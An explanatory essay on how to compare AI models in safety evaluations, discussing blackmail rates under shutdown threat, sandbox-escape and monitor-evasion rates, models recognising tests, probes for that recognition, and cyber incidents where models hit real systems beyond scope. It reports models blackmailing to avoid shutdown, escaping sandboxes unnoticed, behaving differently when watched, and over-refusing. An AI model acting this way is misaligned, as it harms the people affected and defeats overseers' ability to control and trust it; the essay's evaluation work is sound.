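In *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues had 16 models from several developers handle email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model and counted the runs in which the model resorted to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers could compare these rates without knowing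 how any of the models represented a shutdown or a threat.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario, so the researchers wrote an adapted version, in which o3 blackmailed the executive 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those of the other models, because the new wording may have changed the models' behaviour as well as their understanding.

Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, which Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests a wider range of behaviour but keeps less constant between models. Its first large trial tested 14 models on 111 scenarios. Each scenario began with a short instruction to another language model, the auditor, which played the user, simulated the tools and reacted to what the tested model did. A third model, the judge, scored the transcript. Only the starting instruction was the same for all 14 models. If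 one model refused at once and another asked a question, the auditor replied differently, and the two conversations diverged. The scores also depend on the judge, and language models tend to favour models that make mistakes like their own.

### Rates from test sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and systems a program can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how often three Anthropic models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox.

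| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

The difference between the first two is not meaningful by itself. If the results were independent, Anthropic would need about 120,000 scenarios per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that small. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other two, however, would be very unlikely to arise by chance even with only 100 scenarios per model.

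The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation, has studied more than 30 leading systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In another comparison, published in December 2026, its researchers asked models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitoring program checked their actions but not their written reasoning. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the rates for the least protected sandbox. Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, and an unnamed developer's model, code-named DERWENT, did so in 32%. Earlier models had stayed below 15%.

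Mythos 5.2's rates of 3.1% in one test and 45% in the other are compatible because the tests measure different things. AISI told the models to escape and measured how well they could do it unnoticed, while Anthropic tested the model's tendency to escape, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

The 45% also excludes refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the least protected sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45). An earlier model that never refused and succeeded 15% of the time would have almost the same rate per run. An examiner should exclude refusals when measuring what a model can do, but count them when estimating how often it would escape unnoticed.

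A rate also describes a whole system, not just a network. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model with different safeguards. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, so the rates from that test don't apply to people using Fable.

### When a model recognises the test

Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Other developers' models do this too. In the same testing programme, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that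 an evaluator was reading it.

In 96% of runs the model considered that the situation might be a test, which does not mean it believed so. The figure is still a reason to doubt that every model faced the same situation. Suppose two models receive the inbox with the executive's emails, and one treats the executive as a person while the other treats him as a character in an exercise. Both read the same text, but only the first model's runs show what a model does when it takes the harm to be real.

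This would be differential item functioning, since two models equally inclined to do harm could have different rates if one recognises tests more readily. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model believes it is being evaluated. A model with perfect evaluation invariance could recognise every test without spoiling the comparison.

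Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether the blackmail scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated. This doesn't prove that recognising a test made the model less likely to blackmail, because the model's own statements determined which group each run was in. A run that happened to start cautiously might have been more likely to include both a remark about testing and a harmless reply.

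A model's written comments are also an unreliable measure of whether it recognises a test. In an audit by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, made about 30% more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, the company attributed the increase more to extra refusals and a new way of phrasing them than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. A model that mentions tests when it explains its refusals will seem to suspect tests more often than one that just declines.

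### Looking for recognition inside the models

Research on models' internals can reveal recognition that never appears in the text. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading internal representations review each audit transcript. A judge then scored, from 1 to 10, how far the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. Scores of 2 to 5 mean that the signs are weak or unconnected to anything the model did, and scores of 6 or more mean that they connect to a concrete choice or action. cheema gives the share of transcripts with a score of at least 6:

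| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

These figures suggest that recognising a test affects recent models to different degrees. They are less direct than a count of actions because they depend on readings that may be more accurate for one model than another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

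A study of smaller, open models illustrates how far internal signs and statements can come apart. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used 400 texts, half of them labelled as evaluation and half as ordinary deployment, with 11 models from three families. Manek looked for the distinction in two ways:

1. For each layer, take 203 pairs of other prompts, average the activations for each label, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the layer's space. Measure how well a text's position along this direction separates the two kinds of text.
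2. Ask the model directly which kind of text it is.

The table gives five of the models. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Model | AUROC at the best layer | Position of that layer | Right when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.87 | 38% of the way through | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.79 | 97% | 48% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.76 | 89% | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.75 | 2% | 62% |
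| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.59 | 30% | 51% |

The small Gemma model and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model have almost the same internal signal, but one answers correctly much more often. Llama has the strongest signal but does no better than guessing, although it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions. Ranking these models by their answers about tests would give a different order from ranking them by their activations.

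Model size doesn't explain the differences either. In the Gemma family the signal weakened as the models grew, while in the Qwen family it rose, fell and partly recovered. In both families, the layer with the strongest signal tended to come earlier in larger models, so a detector built for a fixed layer could work on one model and miss the signal in another from the same family.

Several problems limit what can be concluded from the gap between the two measures. An AUROC and a percentage of right answers are on different scales, and choosing the best of many layers makes the internal signal look somewhat stronger than it is. More importantly, as Manek stresses, the models may not use these directions. These models are also much weaker than the ones in current safety tests. The study does establish that neither a model's failure to mention testing nor a readable signal inside it is enough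 to tell whether recognising the test changed its behaviour.

### How much recognition could explain

Could Mythos 5.2 have a lower rate than Mythos 5 only because it recognises the test? A little algebra gives a limit. Let s be the share of scenarios in which recognition affects what the model does, r₁ the rate of sandbox violations in those scenarios, and r₂ the rate in all the others. Then

3.1% = s · r₁ + (1 − s) · r₂.

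In the case most damaging to the test, recognition prevents every violation, so r₁ is zero and r₂ = 3.1% / (1 − s).

| Share of scenarios affected | Rate in the others |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 92% | 39% |
| 96% | 78% |

If recognition affected 43% of the scenarios, as it did in the audit, Mythos 5.2's violation rate would still be far below Mythos 5's 39%. To explain the whole improvement, recognition would have to suppress violations completely in about 92% of scenarios. AISI's test found a higher figure, 96%, but that includes runs in which the model merely considered the possibility of being tested. The 43% and 96% figures come from other tests, so neither can simply be used for s. On this evidence, recognition probably explains at most part of the improvement, but nobody outside Anthropic can be confident how large that part is.

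cheema's complaint is that Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.2 recognises a test but published little or nothing on how much, or in which direction, this recognition changes its behaviour. Such effects can be measured. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. An examiner could likewise run one scenario in versions that look more and less like a test and compare how often the behaviour occurs in each.

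The direction is uncertain because a model that believes it is in a simulation may behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then repeated the situation in simulation for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated parts of the evaluation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. If recognition raises the rate in some scenarios, r₁ is above zero and r₂ is lower than the table allows.

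Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised that they were being evaluated. They can agree on every recorded action and still disagree about the cause, since both explanations predict fewer violations in a test.

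Testers are sometimes wrong about the conditions of their own test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the open internet. A model that noticed the connection would have known that its actions could affect real systems, while one that trusted the instructions would not.

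### Actions and what they are taken to mean

Some results of these tests can be compared directly, while others need a claim about what goes on inside the model.

| What the record contains | What needs a reading |
|---|---|
| The model used a file from outside the sandbox | It knew that the file was off limits |
| It threatened an executive | It wanted to avoid being shut down |
| It gave a false answer | It meant to deceive |
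| It wrote that this might be a test | It believed that this was a test |

Even the left-hand column involves some judgement, because two people could disagree about whether an indirectly worded message counts as a threat. But both can read the message, and they can apply one rule to every model. To establish deception, they would also need evidence that the model had the correct answer and gave the false one to mislead.

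In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. On OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and gave more false answers. OpenAI took the refusals as a sign that the Claude models were aware of their own uncertainty, but general caution could produce the same number of refusals. To distinguish between these explanations, an examiner could check whether a model declines mainly the questions it gets wrong when pressed for an answer.

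Further observations can rule out some interpretations without access to a model's internals. In the trial of Petri, some models tried to report a company's wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea. A concern to prevent harm does not easily explain these attempts, which fit better with a response to how the story was told. Järviniemi and colleagues compared what Mythos 5 did with what it said. It often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This makes it harder to excuse the attacks as an honest mistake about what was real, though the model might have represented the situation differently when acting than when answering.

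The main reason to compare behaviour is that harm comes from what models do. If a model enters someone's systems, that person is no better off because the model believed the systems were simulated. Outsiders can also count actions to check a developer's claims, and to compare models from different companies even when the models' internals aren't comparable. Järviniemi and colleagues found that other providers' models produced results similar to those of Mythos 5. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

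Good behaviour is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only as long as that serves some other goal. No finite set of scenarios can rule this out. A low rate of bad behaviour in one kind of scenario is also little evidence of a low rate in others, since safety benchmarks measure at least two separate things. The 96% blackmail rate came from a scenario built to leave a model few other ways to reach its goal, so it can't be used to estimate how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone.

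A large test can still detect violations by a model that is good at recognising tests, if the model sometimes fails to recognise one. For example, a model might recognise 96% of the scenarios as tests and never commit a violation in those, but commit one in 39% of the scenarios it takes to be real. Its overall violation rate would be 0.04 · 0.39, or about 1.6%. If the scenarios are independent, it would have roughly a 79% chance of committing at least one violation in 100 scenarios, and a 99.96% chance in 500.
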